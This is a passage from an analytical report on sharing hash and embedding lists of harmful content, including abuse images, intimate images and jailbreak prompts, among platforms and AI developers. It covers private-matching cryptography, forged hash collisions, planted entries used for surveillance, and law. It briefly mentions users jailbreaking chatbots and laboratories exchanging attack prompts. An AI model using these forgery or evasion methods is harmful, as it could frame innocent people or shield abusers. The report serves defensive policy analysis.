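A protocol also has less work to do if it can rule out most of the list before measuring any distances. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) presents protocols for messaging services that can't see the pictures their users send. In the near-match version, the service sorts its PDQ hashes into buckets. The user's phone works out which bucket its picture belongs to and fetches that bucket through private information retrieval, which hides the choice of bucket from the server. The phone and the server then test whether the picture's hash is close to any hash in the bucket.

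*Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end to end encrypted communications*, a talk given to internet engineers, describes a method in which the server learns whether a picture's hash is within a set distance of a forbidden one, but the user does not.

Besides the 27.5 seconds per picture, the protocol needed 37.2 seconds of setup for a list of about a million hashes. It also missed nearly 17% of slightly edited copies. Kulshrestha and Mayer call their designs practical for mobile devices, but some of them let the phone see the listed hashes. Yiqing Hua and colleagues call the overhead of the private version prohibitive in *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing*. They seem to be right for a list of this size, because the timings come from a workstation and a phone would be slower.

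Hua and colleagues' method saves time by revealing a little of the fingerprint. The user's device computes a PDQ hash, picks 9 of its 256 bits at random and flips each with a probability of 5%. It sends these bits and their positions to the server, which puts the list entries that match enough of these bits into a bucket. The bucket contains 9.3% of the list on average and includes the similar pictures at least 95% of the time.

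The researchers tested how much the nine bits reveal by simulating 1.2 million requests based on pictures shared on Twitter. The server looked for one popular image that made up 0.2% of the requests. Without the random flips, 53% of its positive identifications were right. With them, the figure fell to about 40% when the server had to find up to half of the cases. That is still 200 times the rate for a blind guess, so the server learns a good deal about someone who sends a picture it is already looking for. If it can link several requests to the same picture, it can average out the flips and identify the picture almost perfectly.

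After choosing a bucket, the user and the server must compare the picture with the entries in it. The simplest way is for the server to send the user the hashes in the bucket. It could instead send secure sketches, from which the user can recover a hash only if they already have a similar one. The most private option is general two-party computation, in which both sides run an encrypted calculation and the user sees only the answer.

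The table gives the cost of checking one picture against 2^20 PDQ hashes, or about 1.05 million.

| Method | Time | Data sent | What the user learns | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list sent to the user | 3.1 s | 77 MB | every hash | nothing |
| Bucket of hashes | 0.06 s | 0.9 MB | every hash in the bucket | nine noisy bits |
| Bucket with secure sketches | 12 s | 3.7 MB | hashes close to one the user has | nine noisy bits |
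| Bucket with two-party computation | 20 s | 2.4 GB | match or no match | nine noisy bits |
| Kulshrestha and Mayer | 27.5 s, after 37.2 s of setup | less than 2.4 GB | nothing | match or no match |

The comparison is rough because Hua and colleagues measured the first four methods between two cloud machines with a fast connection, while the last set of timings comes from a single workstation.

The fastest method suits Hua and colleagues' purpose of warning people about misinformation, but it would not keep a blocklist secret from its members. If every query returned a different random 9.3% of the list, 50 queries would return more than 99% of it.

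Two-party computation hides the list much better, but it would overwhelm a large platform. With a billion uploads a day and 20 seconds per upload, about 234,000 comparisons would be running at any moment, each with its own 2.4 gigabytes of traffic. The keyserver design for exact matches needed only 32 bytes per request in each direction. Near matching requires so much computation and traffic that it is realistic only for a small share of uploads, such as those a classifier has already marked as suspicious.

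### Searching encrypted embeddings

Embeddings suit a different tool, homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it. It handles addition and multiplication fairly well, and cosine similarity needs only those two operations when every embedding has a length of 1. A server can multiply a user's encrypted embedding by each embedding in its database and return encrypted scores that only the user can read.

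Searching a large database this way is slow because the server can't take the usual shortcuts. An ordinary search index repeatedly picks the group closest to the query and ignores the others. *Holo-NN* (Gipson, 2026) explains that such decisions are impractical under fully homomorphic encryption, which supports any calculation. Gipson's method replaces them with a single multiplication of a matrix by the encrypted query.

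The user can also make those decisions. In *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (2026), the server first scores broad groups of embeddings. The user decrypts the scores and chooses where to look next. Each search then scores between 65,000 and 110,000 of the 1.39 billion candidates, which one graphics processor can handle. Extrapolating from an earlier system, the paper estimates that scoring the whole database would take about 1,100 graphics processors.

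Apple's researchers designed a system for many users searching at once. In *Wally* (2024), by Asi, Boemer and colleagues, the server divides its embeddings into clusters and gives every user the centre of each cluster. A search then takes four steps:

1. The user's device picks the clusters closest to its embedding.
2. It encrypts the embedding and sends it, with the cluster numbers, through a service that removes the sender's identity. It adds one or two fake queries for each real one.
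3. The server computes encrypted scores for every entry in the requested clusters.
4. The device decrypts the scores, finds the best match and privately fetches any information attached to it.

The server sees only how often users request each cluster, with the fake queries mixed in. One user's searches can make any pattern of requests at most about 11% more likely, apart from a very small chance of failure. This guarantee assumes the server and the anonymising service do not collude.

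For a database of 3.2 million entries, an earlier system, Tiptoe, handled 909 queries a second on 10,000 processor cores and sent 17.4 megabytes per query. With batches of 500,000 queries, Wally handled 7 to 29 times as many and sent about 0.6 to 2.6 megabytes per query. Wally might keep up with a billion uploads a day on the same amount of hardware. As an example of its use, Asi and colleagues describe photo software that looks up extra information about users' pictures in the background. They have released their encryption library as open source.

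These systems were built to hide the query, and most do much less to hide the database. According to *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (2026), Tiptoe searches public documents, so its database needs no protection. A Wally user receives the centre of every cluster and a score for every entry in the clusters they search. If the database were a blocklist, a dishonest member could use those scores to see how close a guess came to each of those entries. Several attacks that rebuild text from embeddings depend on this kind of feedback.

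A blocklist's server would therefore have to reduce each score to "match" or "no match" before the member decrypted it. That means comparing an encrypted number with a threshold, which homomorphic encryption does badly. Son and colleagues approximate this comparison in a protocol for cosine similarity, according to Blass and Noubir, but their protocol requires the sender's entries to be at least twice the threshold apart. A list with several wordings of one banned prompt would probably not meet that condition.

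### How a wide threshold helps someone guess

Even if a protocol hides everything except the answer, a member can still submit guesses. Exact matching tests one item per guess, while near matching tests every item within the threshold. In the 16-bit example, covering every possible hash would take 65,536 exact guesses. With a threshold of 3, each guess covers 697 hashes, and a few hundred well-chosen guesses would cover all 65,536.

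Real perceptual hashes are too long for anyone to cover all the possibilities this way. PDQ's designers recommended thresholds between 32 and 70, according to Hua and colleagues. Even at 70, one guess covers only about one in ten trillion of the possible hashes. But someone who guesses with real pictures does better, because many pictures in circulation resemble each other. In the Twitter data, 2.85% of requests were for a picture with more than 100 close neighbours at a threshold of 32, rising to 5.23% at a threshold of 70. One answer about such a picture also covers its neighbours.

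Matching near-copies probably helps a guesser more when the content is text. Embeddings match paraphrases, so he needs roughly one guess per subject instead of one per wording. He learns less from a match, which shows only that something similar is listed, but that may be enough for a competitor who wants to know what kinds of misuse another laboratory has found.

The operator can compensate for this by lowering the query limit, as far as honest members' needs allow. The heavy computation that near matching requires also slows a guesser down. At 27.5 seconds per guess, one machine would need about 350 years to make 400 million guesses. Faster protocols would remove that obstacle for guessers as well as for honest members.

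### How long the encryption will last

Anyone who takes part in an exchange can save the messages and wait for a better way to break them. A large quantum computer could recover the secret exponents used in a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Someone with the saved messages could then test guesses against the other side's items, as they could with an ordinary hashed list.

Near matching can put more at risk than exact matching. Blass and Noubir's protocol also uses elliptic curves that a large quantum computer could break, and its messages contain the encrypted fingerprints themselves. An attacker who broke the encryption would have perceptual hashes or coarse embeddings to work from, and wouldn't need to guess the content first.

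How much this matters depends on how long an entry has to stay secret. A prompt that defeats today's models may be useless in a few years, but a picture of an abused child could harm the child for life. Ordinary encrypted messages face a similar risk. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, writes that companies have moved faster to replace key-exchange methods than digital signatures because they want to protect against future quantum decryption.

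Much homomorphic encryption, including Wally's scheme, is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers chose certain lattice problems because they expected them to be hard even for quantum computers. Wally's scheme relies on structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern.

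In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reviewed an algorithm that attacks certain structured-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE, the family of problems behind Wally's scheme. The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than exponentially as the structured parts of the lattice get larger. Making those parts larger would therefore add less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

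The attack is far from practical against the two current US standards based on structured lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even their smallest versions, and that older attacks would take vastly less computation. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers its other findings meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems can resist quantum computers.

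The assessment does not mention homomorphic encryption by name. It predicts that researchers will soon improve the attack, but leaves open whether the improvements will make the US standards "or other practical structured-lattice systems" easier to break. In the meantime, it recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because breaking the older systems would take far fewer quantum resources than the new attack. It also recommends designing systems so that operators can quickly replace a broken scheme. Replacing the scheme would protect later comparisons of a list, but not messages that someone had already recorded.

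## Misusing a shared list without reconstructing its contents

Finding out whether a file is on a shared list can let someone do harm, even if nobody can rebuild a picture from the list or break its encryption. Suppose a man is blackmailing a teenager with a picture that only the two of them have, and she reports it to Take It Down. If he finds out that the picture's hash is on the list, he knows she has asked for help. If a file that never left a private group of abusers appears on a list, the group can guess that a member has talked or that police have seized his computer.

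Both examples are hypothetical. Testing an abuse image on a platform would also be risky, because a match can lead to a report to NCMEC. But someone who holds the list can test pictures in private. *Outside Looking In* (2022), which reviews ways of moderating encrypted services, raises this problem for lists stored on users' own devices.

People without the list can learn about it from what a platform blocks. WeChat, a Chinese messaging app with more than a billion users, drops banned pictures without alerting the sender, and the recipient gets nothing. In Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019), researchers who controlled accounts at both ends of a chat found 220 blocked pictures. Many concerned news events or criticised the government. Of 111 pictures that WeChat blocked somewhere, it blocked 109 in group chats but only 36 in chats between two people. These results showed what was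 on WeChat's lists and that the company applied different lists to different features.

Testing whether a picture is on a list can also get it added. WeChat let a new file through the first time and analysed it afterwards. If its software classified the picture as sensitive, WeChat added the file's MD5 hash to the list and blocked the next copy. Citizen Lab's *WeChat Surveillance Explained* (2020) reports that even files sent between accounts registered outside China ended up on the list this way.

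Holding the list, or even just the hash function, also helps people keep banned pictures from being detected.

### Harmless pictures that match

WeChat's use of MD5 allowed a second kind of misuse. Citizen Lab altered two files, a banned picture commemorating the dissident Liu Xiaobo and its own logo, so that both had the same MD5 hash but looked unchanged. After the researchers sent the banned picture, WeChat blocked the logo too. This requires control over both files, so nobody could use it to block a popular picture already in circulation.

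A forger needs only the perceptual hash of a banned picture to make a different picture match it, and every member has that hash if the operator sends out a plain list. Prokos and colleagues took 30 random pairs of ordinary photographs and altered one picture in each pair until its hash matched the other's. They succeeded with all 30 pairs for PDQ and with up to 90% for PhotoDNA, after a few hours of computing.

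The PDQ result is weaker than it looks because the researchers accepted a difference of up to 90 bits, three times the recommended threshold of 30. They could reduce the difference to zero, but the altered pictures then had a lot of visible noise. The PhotoDNA forgeries stayed much clearer, even when the hashes were very close.

Deryck and colleagues have since made PhotoDNA matches much easier to forge. Their attacks run quickly on a laptop and produce exact matches, whereas earlier attacks took hours and produced only near matches. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), anonymous users forged several NeuralHash matches within 48 hours of its code being published.

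Someone could get an innocent person reported by sending him a joke picture forged to have the same hash as an abuse image. He might save it or pass it on. *Bugs in our Pockets* notes that people already harass journalists by sending them real abuse images and then reporting them, and that automatic reporting could allow this on a larger scale. Prokos and colleagues point out that providers often ban the accounts they report, even if police later find that the match was wrong.

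A forger who can see the alerts, such as a dishonest employee, could also use a forged picture to learn who forwards it. Many forged pictures could keep reviewers too busy to deal with real ones.

### Different people with the same hash

Some false matches happen without a forger. NeuralHash produces 96-bit hashes, which have about 8 × 10^28 possible values. If it spread pictures evenly over those values, the first match between two different pictures should come after about 2^48 pictures, or 281 trillion. This is far fewer than the number of possible values because each new picture can match any earlier one. With celebrity portraits, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found the first match after about 2^16 pictures, or roughly 70,000.

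The lopsided bits described earlier explain only part of this. The researchers calculated that they alone would have reduced the expected wait to about 12 trillion pictures. Most of the remaining gap probably exists because the bits depend on one another, so knowing some helps predict the rest. Two independent bits should agree about half the time. For faces, 14% of pairs of bits agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people.

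The table shows results for 202,599 portraits. The last column gives the share of near-duplicates, such as the same photograph with a different filter, that the hash failed to match.

| Hash and matching rule | Portraits hashed before the first false match | False matches in total | Near-duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical hashes only | about 70,000 | 12 | 65% |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | about 131,000 | 1 | 24% |
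| PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 | about 25,000 | 32 | 18% |

An equally large collection of pictures without people produced no false matches with either hash. Celebrity portraits are unusually alike, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to abuse images. A real list would probably produce fewer false matches than the portraits did, as the very low rate in Apple's own test also suggests.

Even so, the results cast doubt on official figures. In 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was at most one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this number to a 2019 report by PhotoDNA's co-creator Hany Farid, where they found no explanation of how he arrived at it.

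Their own single false match at a distance of 150 came from about 20 billion pairs of portraits. A platform compares each upload with every entry on its list, so at the same rate, a list of 12.1 million portraits would produce a false match for about one uploaded portrait in 1,600. One match is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a platform that accused people based on a single match would run a real risk of being wrong.

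The same weakness gives the people on a list some protection, because a hash identifies a face less precisely than its length suggests. Suppose someone compared 100,000 portraits with a list of a million NeuralHashes of faces. For portraits, NeuralHash behaves like an ideal hash with only about 1.7 billion possible values, so they should expect nearly 60 accidental matches and could not tell from a match alone whose picture was listed.

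This doesn't help much against someone who tests one picture that he already suspects is listed. The chance of an accidental match with any of the million entries would be about 0.06%, so he could trust a "yes". He could trust a "no" less if his copy differed slightly from the listed one.

### Entries that do not belong on the list

A list can also flag harmless pictures if someone adds the wrong entries. In its 2021 security review, Apple assumed that a child-safety organisation could do this by mistake or under coercion. A company that receives only hashes cannot tell whether a hash came from a protest poster or an abuse image.

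Governments have extended filters in this way before. *Bugs in our Pockets* describes Green Dam, software that China ordered to be installed on all PCs sold there from 2009. The public was told it was a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

Honest mistakes can also do damage. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes one in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). In January 2022 Meta removed a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating someone, because it matched an entry in the company's internal list for criminal organisations. A reviewer had added the cartoon to the list by mistake, even though Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree.

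Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210. This set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still on the list. Meta dealt with the error only after the Board took up the case.

Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that more of its teams would adopt a feature that suspends a list entry after a small number of successful appeals. It declined to publish error rates for wrongly listed content, arguing that the figures could confuse people without more context.

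Meta could look at the cartoon and count the appeals in one place, but members of a shared list might not be able to do either. If 20 companies had each received about ten of the 215 appeals, perhaps none would have noticed the pattern.

Having a curator look at every submission doesn't fully solve the problem. An attacker can craft and submit a picture that the curator rightly judges to be illegal, but whose hash also matches something else, such as a photograph of a political rival.

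Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, tested how well such entries could turn a list into a surveillance tool. They used animal pictures as stand-ins for illegal ones and tried to make the list flag photographs taken at a chosen place. With 5,000 planted entries on a list of 100,000, it flagged more than 40% of those photographs. Anyone who received the flagged photographs could see who had been at that place. In rooms the researchers had photographed beforehand, the rate was 72% for NeuralHash and 43% for PDQ.

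Hooda and colleagues used looser matching rules than usual. They allowed about 83 differing bits for PDQ, so a list with the recommended threshold would flag fewer photographs. On the other hand, the attack might be easier in practice than planting 5% of a list would be. A photograph has to match only one entry, so the number of planted entries matters more than their share of the list, and 5,000 entries would make up 0.04% of NCMEC's. They also found that matching strict enough to prevent the surveillance would have cut NeuralHash's detection of altered illegal pictures from 40% to 2%.

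An attacker might also delete entries, a risk that *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) mentions alongside unwanted additions. Members who had never seen the original pictures would have trouble noticing a missing entry.

### What the safeguards leave open

Human review before any action should stop most forged matches, since a reviewer can see that a joke picture is not an abuse image. It also helps against planted entries if reviewers judge the picture itself rather than relying on the list. Apple's reviewers would have checked only whether matching pictures showed child sexual abuse, so a planted protest poster would have led to no reports unless someone had also coerced the reviewers.

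Review works less well when the rules leave room for judgement. When the Colombian user appealed, Meta agreed that the cartoon did not break the rule Meta had first cited, but wrongly kept it offline under another rule.

On encrypted services, review also exposes private pictures to the company's staff. Prokos and colleagues point out that the staff could include spies, and cite the 2019 prosecution of Twitter employees for allegedly spying on critics of Saudi Arabia.

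A second perceptual hash makes forging harder because a forged picture has to match both hashes. The technology blog Educated Guesswork argues that the second hash must be secret as well as independent of the first, or a forger could try to match both. Apple could have kept the second hash on its own servers and replaced it after a leak. If the members of a shared list do their own matching, each needs the second hash, and a dishonest employee at any of them could pass it on.

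The second hash would also catch many of the doctored pictures that slip past a curator, because the political rival's photograph would probably match under the first hash but not the second. It would not help against an ordinary planted entry, such as an unaltered protest poster, because copies of the poster would match under both hashes.

Apple requires two organisations under different governments to supply each entry, but this rule offers less protection if the organisations copy entries from each other without checking them. Two hotlines might also each come across a doctored picture that looks illegal and add it in good faith. Public checks on who approved the entry would then confirm that both hotlines had.

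None of these safeguards would help the blackmailed teenager, because the entry is genuine and the match is correct. A limit on queries would not help her either, since the blackmailer needs to test only one picture. A platform could hide the result from him by accepting the upload and removing it later without notice, but he could still check from another account.

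## Choices in building a list shared among AI developers

A list of fingerprints blocks repeats of content that has already been fingerprinted. AI developers find repeats much more often among their inputs than among their outputs. Repeated inputs include pictures in training data, photographs that users upload for editing, and attack prompts that people copy from one another.

New material now arrives in large amounts. Google's Brooks (2026) writes in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* that NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports involving AI-generated content in 2025. This figure covers all companies but evidently excludes Amazon's 1.1 million reports about training data. In 30 days in mid-2026, Google's classifiers tagged roughly 50,000 files as likely AI-generated, about 6% of the files they analysed.

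Google tagged the 50,000 files in reports to NCMEC, and Brooks doesn't separate the files that hash matching found from those that classifiers found, so the total is not a count of what hashes missed. But hash matching could not have found files that nobody had seen before. Lists also grow slowly. At three reviews per file, NCMEC's analysts would need to do 150,000 reviews for one month of Google's tagged files.

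Classifiers can recognise new material, but they raise more false alarms than matching against a list. If a developer's models produce a billion outputs a day and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, the developer would have about 100,000 false alarms to deal with every day. A match with a well-kept list is better evidence, because a person has already looked at the listed item.

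Training a classifier also takes examples, and AI developers may not hold CSAM. They may be able to use another organisation's classifier instead. Google gives its Child Safety Toolkit free to qualifying organisations, and a police task force in Wyoming uses Google's Content Safety API to sort digital evidence. The Tech Coalition recommends filtering both inputs and outputs as well as sharing signals.

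Fingerprints also provide only part of the information laboratories want from one another. The Frontier Model Forum lets its members use shared information to detect misuse, test their models, and generate synthetic data for safety training. Testing a model requires the prompt itself or a good description of it, which a hash doesn't provide.

### Five ways to share

Developers could pool what they have flagged in at least five ways, which differ mainly in who ends up holding the fingerprints.

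| Arrangement | What leaks, and to whom | Accuracy | Cost | Who must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member gets the list | Members and thieves can test guesses freely and try to rebuild content | Good for near-copies | Low | Every member and its staff |
| One body holds the list and answers queries | The body sees the list and the queries; members see only answers | Good for near-copies | Moderate | The body |
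| Members match by cryptographic protocol | Members see answers and usually the list's length; some near-match protocols reveal more | Complete for identical items; near-match protocols miss some copies | Low for identical items, high for near-copies | Whoever decides what goes on the list |
| Matching runs in secure hardware | Members see only answers, but anyone who breaks the hardware sees everything | Good for near-copies | Moderate | The chip maker, the program's authors and the host |
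| Members share classifiers or written descriptions | Descriptions give members the gist; classifiers may reveal traits of their training data | Finds new material, with more false alarms | High to build, moderate to run | Whoever trained the classifier or wrote the description |

Another option is secure hardware, meaning processors that can run a program in a sealed area the computer's owner can't normally read, and can issue a signed statement of which program is running there. Members would send encrypted fingerprints to such a machine, which would compare them with the list at close to ordinary speed and return only the answers. However, researchers have broken the protection on several widely used designs, in some cases by tampering with a machine they had physical access to. A member would therefore be a poor host, because a dishonest employee there would have the same access.

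A trusted body that runs the matching would see every laboratory's queries. If the queries were embeddings of short prompts, the body could reconstruct many of the prompts and learn what each laboratory's customers ask. Hotlines already fill this role for abuse images, but AI laboratories have no such body for text. The Frontier Model Forum might become one, since it plans to use its sharing system to develop, host and distribute safety tools. It has not said that these would include a matching service.

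Cryptographic matching of near-copies looks more practical for AI laboratories than for photo platforms, provided that a classifier chooses what to check. The most private method that Hua and colleagues measured took 20 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes to check one picture against a million hashes. At that rate, checking 100,000 flagged outputs a day would mean about 23 comparisons running at any moment and 240 terabytes of daily traffic. But a new list would be much shorter. If traffic shrinks in proportion to the list, 10,000 entries would reduce it to about 2.4 terabytes a day, which a large company could manage. These figures are for picture hashes, and a private comparison of text embeddings might need more time and data.

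A classifier that runs first also makes it easier to limit guessing, because honest members then need fewer queries.

### Three items, three different answers

The right arrangement depends on the content. The table compares three hypothetical items.

| | Synthetic abuse image | Intimate image, reported by the adult in it | Page of dangerous technical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers if it returns | Any real child whose likeness it uses | The person in it | Potential victims among the public |
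| Does the gist alone do harm? | Little, since the list's subject is known | Yes, if someone recognises the person | Little |
| Who could guess it? | Someone who has the file | A former partner or blackmailer who has the file | Someone who has the text; anyone could guess the subject |
| Best fit | Vetted members get the list, and classifiers look for new images | One body holds the list, and members match privately | Members share classifiers and descriptions |

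The harm from a leaked fingerprint of a synthetic abuse image depends largely on whether the child is real. A thief who reconstructed a blurred picture of an invented child from a stolen fingerprint would gain little. But the Tech Coalition points out that people also use generators to alter pictures of real children, and in those cases a rough likeness could hurt the person shown. Moderators often can't tell the two kinds apart, so the list's keeper would be wise to protect every entry as if it showed a real child.

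Even so, it makes sense to give vetted developers a copy of the list, because they need it to check training data and private matching is too slow for that many pictures. At 20 seconds per picture, one machine would take more than 3,000 years to check five billion. Where a developer can use either PDQ or PhotoDNA hashes, the hotlines can limit the damage from a theft by supplying PDQ, because researchers have had much less success rebuilding pictures from it. Classifiers then have to handle newly generated pictures.

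An adult's intimate image calls for more secrecy. Perhaps nobody else has seen it, and if a version rebuilt from the hash showed the person's hair, build and room, a colleague might recognise them even if a stranger would not. In Britain, the charity SWGfL runs StopNCII, a service for adults that computes the hash on the user's own device, as Take It Down does.

AI developers also have less use for this list than social networks do. Someone who wants to make a fake nude of a woman in a reported picture will probably upload an ordinary clothed photograph of her, which isn't on the list, and the generator's output will be new. The list helps only if someone uploads the reported picture itself, perhaps to alter it. A developer could run a nudity classifier on uploads and send private queries about the few it flags. Its staff would never hold the list, and the overhead of each query would matter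 less because there would be few of them.

Finally, suppose a user gets past a chatbot's safeguards and has it write dangerous instructions. An exact hash of those instructions would almost never match the chatbot's next version. An embedding might, but it might also match a safety lecture on the same subject. A classifier trained on both dangerous instructions and safety lectures would probably separate them better.

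The page's length would give its embedding some protection, but splitting the page into short passages to catch excerpts would weaken that protection. A written description avoids this risk because the company that found the output can tell other laboratories what kind of request succeeded and how the user disguised it without sharing the quantities and steps.

The prompt that produced the page is a better candidate for a fingerprint list than the page itself, because people copy prompts that work. An attacker could recover a short prompt from its embedding more easily, but this matters less among companies that already exchange jailbreaks in some form. The companies could remove users' personal details from the prompts and apply a secret rotation to the embeddings to protect them from outsiders. A member that broke the rotation would mostly find prompts that its partners might have sent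 it anyway.

### How existing programmes control access

Lantern relies on vetting more than on cryptography. To join, a company has to show the Tech Coalition that it has a team able to review signals and investigate by hand, and a privacy policy that tells users how it shares their information. Members may share a signal only if it:

- relates to a breach of the member's own rules against child sexual exploitation,
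- is necessary and proportionate for dealing with that breach,
- complies with the law, Lantern's legal agreement and the member's published terms.

Lantern restricts access further for its most sensitive signals. If the main offender appears to be a minor, the member double-checks whether it needs to share the signal and, if so, sends it only to the company directly concerned. An AI laboratory could likewise send a prompt that attacks one competitor's model only to that competitor, since the others would have little use for it.

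Members can also withdraw their own entries. They removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 24,905 hashes. Removing an entry from a central database is simple, but a company that has copied the entry to its own systems must delete its copy too.

These rules suit investigators better than automatic filters. In 2025, 22 of Lantern's 31 members worked through its web interface, and only five fetched signals directly with software. A laboratory that checked a billion outputs a day couldn't investigate each one by hand, but it could let software withhold a single output and still require human review before suspending an account.

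Even vetted members can disagree about what belongs on the list. The consultancy BSR, which assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, found that some companies treat explicit pictures that teenagers take of themselves like any other abuse image, while others give them low priority. If companies shared such entries, more platforms might act against the teenagers, some of whom might be prosecuted. BSR also warned that moderators and software misjudge age, and that some models overestimate the age of children of colour more often than that of white children. These errors can keep an abuse image off the list.

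Computer-generated images are another source of disagreement, because some companies may treat them differently if no real victim is involved. The industry had no settled approach at the time of the assessment. The Tech Coalition later asked BSR to review the sharing of AI-related signals. BSR expected AI to increase the volume of abuse material and the number of offenders who are minors, and to require more detailed reports to the police. A shared list of AI outputs would face all these difficulties, and each laboratory would also have its own usage policy.

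### What regulators require

The British regulator Ofcom covers the security of hash lists in its *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, which it issued in final form in February 2025. The keeper of a database of CSAM hashes should secure it against "unauthorised access, interference or exploitation", including by its own staff and contractors. Companies that use the hashes should have a policy for protecting their copies in the same way. Ofcom lets these companies choose the method, so they can comply without keyed hashes or private matching if their other controls are good enough.

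Ofcom has since extended hash matching to intimate images of adults. Ofcom (2026) expected platforms to have it in place by 30 September or prove that other measures work equally well. Companies that fail in their duties can face fines of up to 10% of global annual revenue. In *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), Ofcom says it wants companies to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's.

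The Open Rights Group (2025), a British digital rights organisation, objects that StopNCII, which runs the intimate-image database, doesn't verify what people submit. Someone could submit a campaign poster or a rival's advertisement. StopNCII can't easily check, because it protects pictures by keeping them even from its own staff.

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) separate verified hashes from unverified ones. The first time content matches an unverified hash, the company should review the content before treating it as illegal. If the hash proves wrong, the company should take reasonable steps to get it removed from the database. The security rule is also slightly weaker for unverified hashes, as it covers unauthorised access and interference but not exploitation. Exploitation may be left out because anyone can submit a picture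 to such a database, so its keeper can't prevent every misuse.

The review rule affects how private a matching protocol can be. A company that learns only that a picture matched can't tell whether the same entry has matched before. For that it would need an entry number, which would also let a dishonest employee see whether two guesses had hit the same entry. To report a wrong entry after a harmless picture matches, the company needs reason to think that the picture's hash and the entry's hash are identical, so the protocol would also have to reveal whether they are.

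These codes apply to services on which users share content with one another, so they cover an AI developer only if it runs such a service, for example a public gallery of generated pictures. A private exchange between laboratories could adopt the same rules voluntarily, and it would be sensible to start with the duties they set for both the list's keeper and its users.

### Whether a fingerprint counts as the picture

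Under U.S. law (*18 U.S.C. § 2258C*), NCMEC may give companies "hash values or other unique identifiers" from its reports, solely to stop the online sexual exploitation of children. It may not include the "actual visual depictions", so Congress evidently assumed that the identifiers were different from the images.

The U.S. Code's definition of a depiction makes this less certain, because it includes electronically stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". An ordinary picture file clearly qualifies, since it is only numbers until software displays it. A prosecutor could argue that a PhotoDNA hash also qualifies, because researchers can now turn one into a rough picture.

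The opposite reading seems stronger. Congress added the permission to share hashes in 2008, in the same act that extended the definition to transmitted data, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It would be odd to permit the sharing of hashes and outlaw them in one act. PhotoDNA dates from 2009, so the lawmakers were probably not thinking of hashes that preserve a picture's layout. But Congress revised the section in 2018, when PhotoDNA was in wide use, and still allowed NCMEC to share hash values. No court seems to have ruled on the question. It is also unclear whether an embedding is a "unique identifier", since it is designed to resemble the embeddings of similar items.

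A picture rebuilt from a hash is legally more dangerous than the hash itself. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2256, child pornography includes depictions whose production involved a real minor, digital images indistinguishable from one of a real minor, and images altered to show an identifiable minor. A blurred reconstruction of a wholly synthetic image could probably be distinguished from a photograph. But if the listed picture was a photograph of a real child, a prosecutor could rely on the first category, which doesn't require the image to be indistinguishable from a real one. A researcher who rebuilt pictures from a real list, even to test its safety, would be taking a serious legal risk.

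In the EU, the main question is whether a fingerprint is personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, sets two conditions in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The information must relate to a person, and someone must be able to identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The answer can differ between holders, so a hash may be personal data for a hotline that has the original picture but anonymous for a company that has only the hash.

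Applied to the three items, this test gives different results:

- A picture of an invented child relates to no real person, so its hash is probably not personal data unless the list links it to the user who made it.
- The adult's intimate image clearly relates to her. Its hash is personal data for anyone who can recognise her from a reconstruction or who already has the picture.
- The page of technical text relates to nobody in particular. A prompt with a name in it does, and vec2text has recovered full names from embeddings often enough to count as a realistic means of identification.

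The guidelines make it hard to treat a whole list as anonymous. The EDPB counts rogue employees and cybercriminals among the people whose ability to identify someone may matter. A company can't claim that it lacks the skill to identify someone if it could easily hire a firm that has it. A contract between the members doesn't count as a legal prohibition, although it can support technical measures. If some entries are personal data, the holder has to treat the whole list as personal data unless it handles those entries separately.

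Better attacks can also change whether an entry counts as personal data. The EDPB says that anonymous data should again count as personal once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and it advises holders to reassess this periodically. Deryck and colleagues' 2026 mathematical description of PhotoDNA would be a good reason to do so. Companies can still lawfully share personal data if they have a legal basis, protect the data and meet their other duties. Those duties can include telling the people concerned who receives their data, even if the recipient can't identify anyone.

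The legal position isn't settled. The EDPB's text is a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). It builds on a judgment of the EU's highest court, *EDPS v SRB*, that institutions interpret differently. The European Commission put its interpretation into a proposed law, and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected it in February, according to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (2026).

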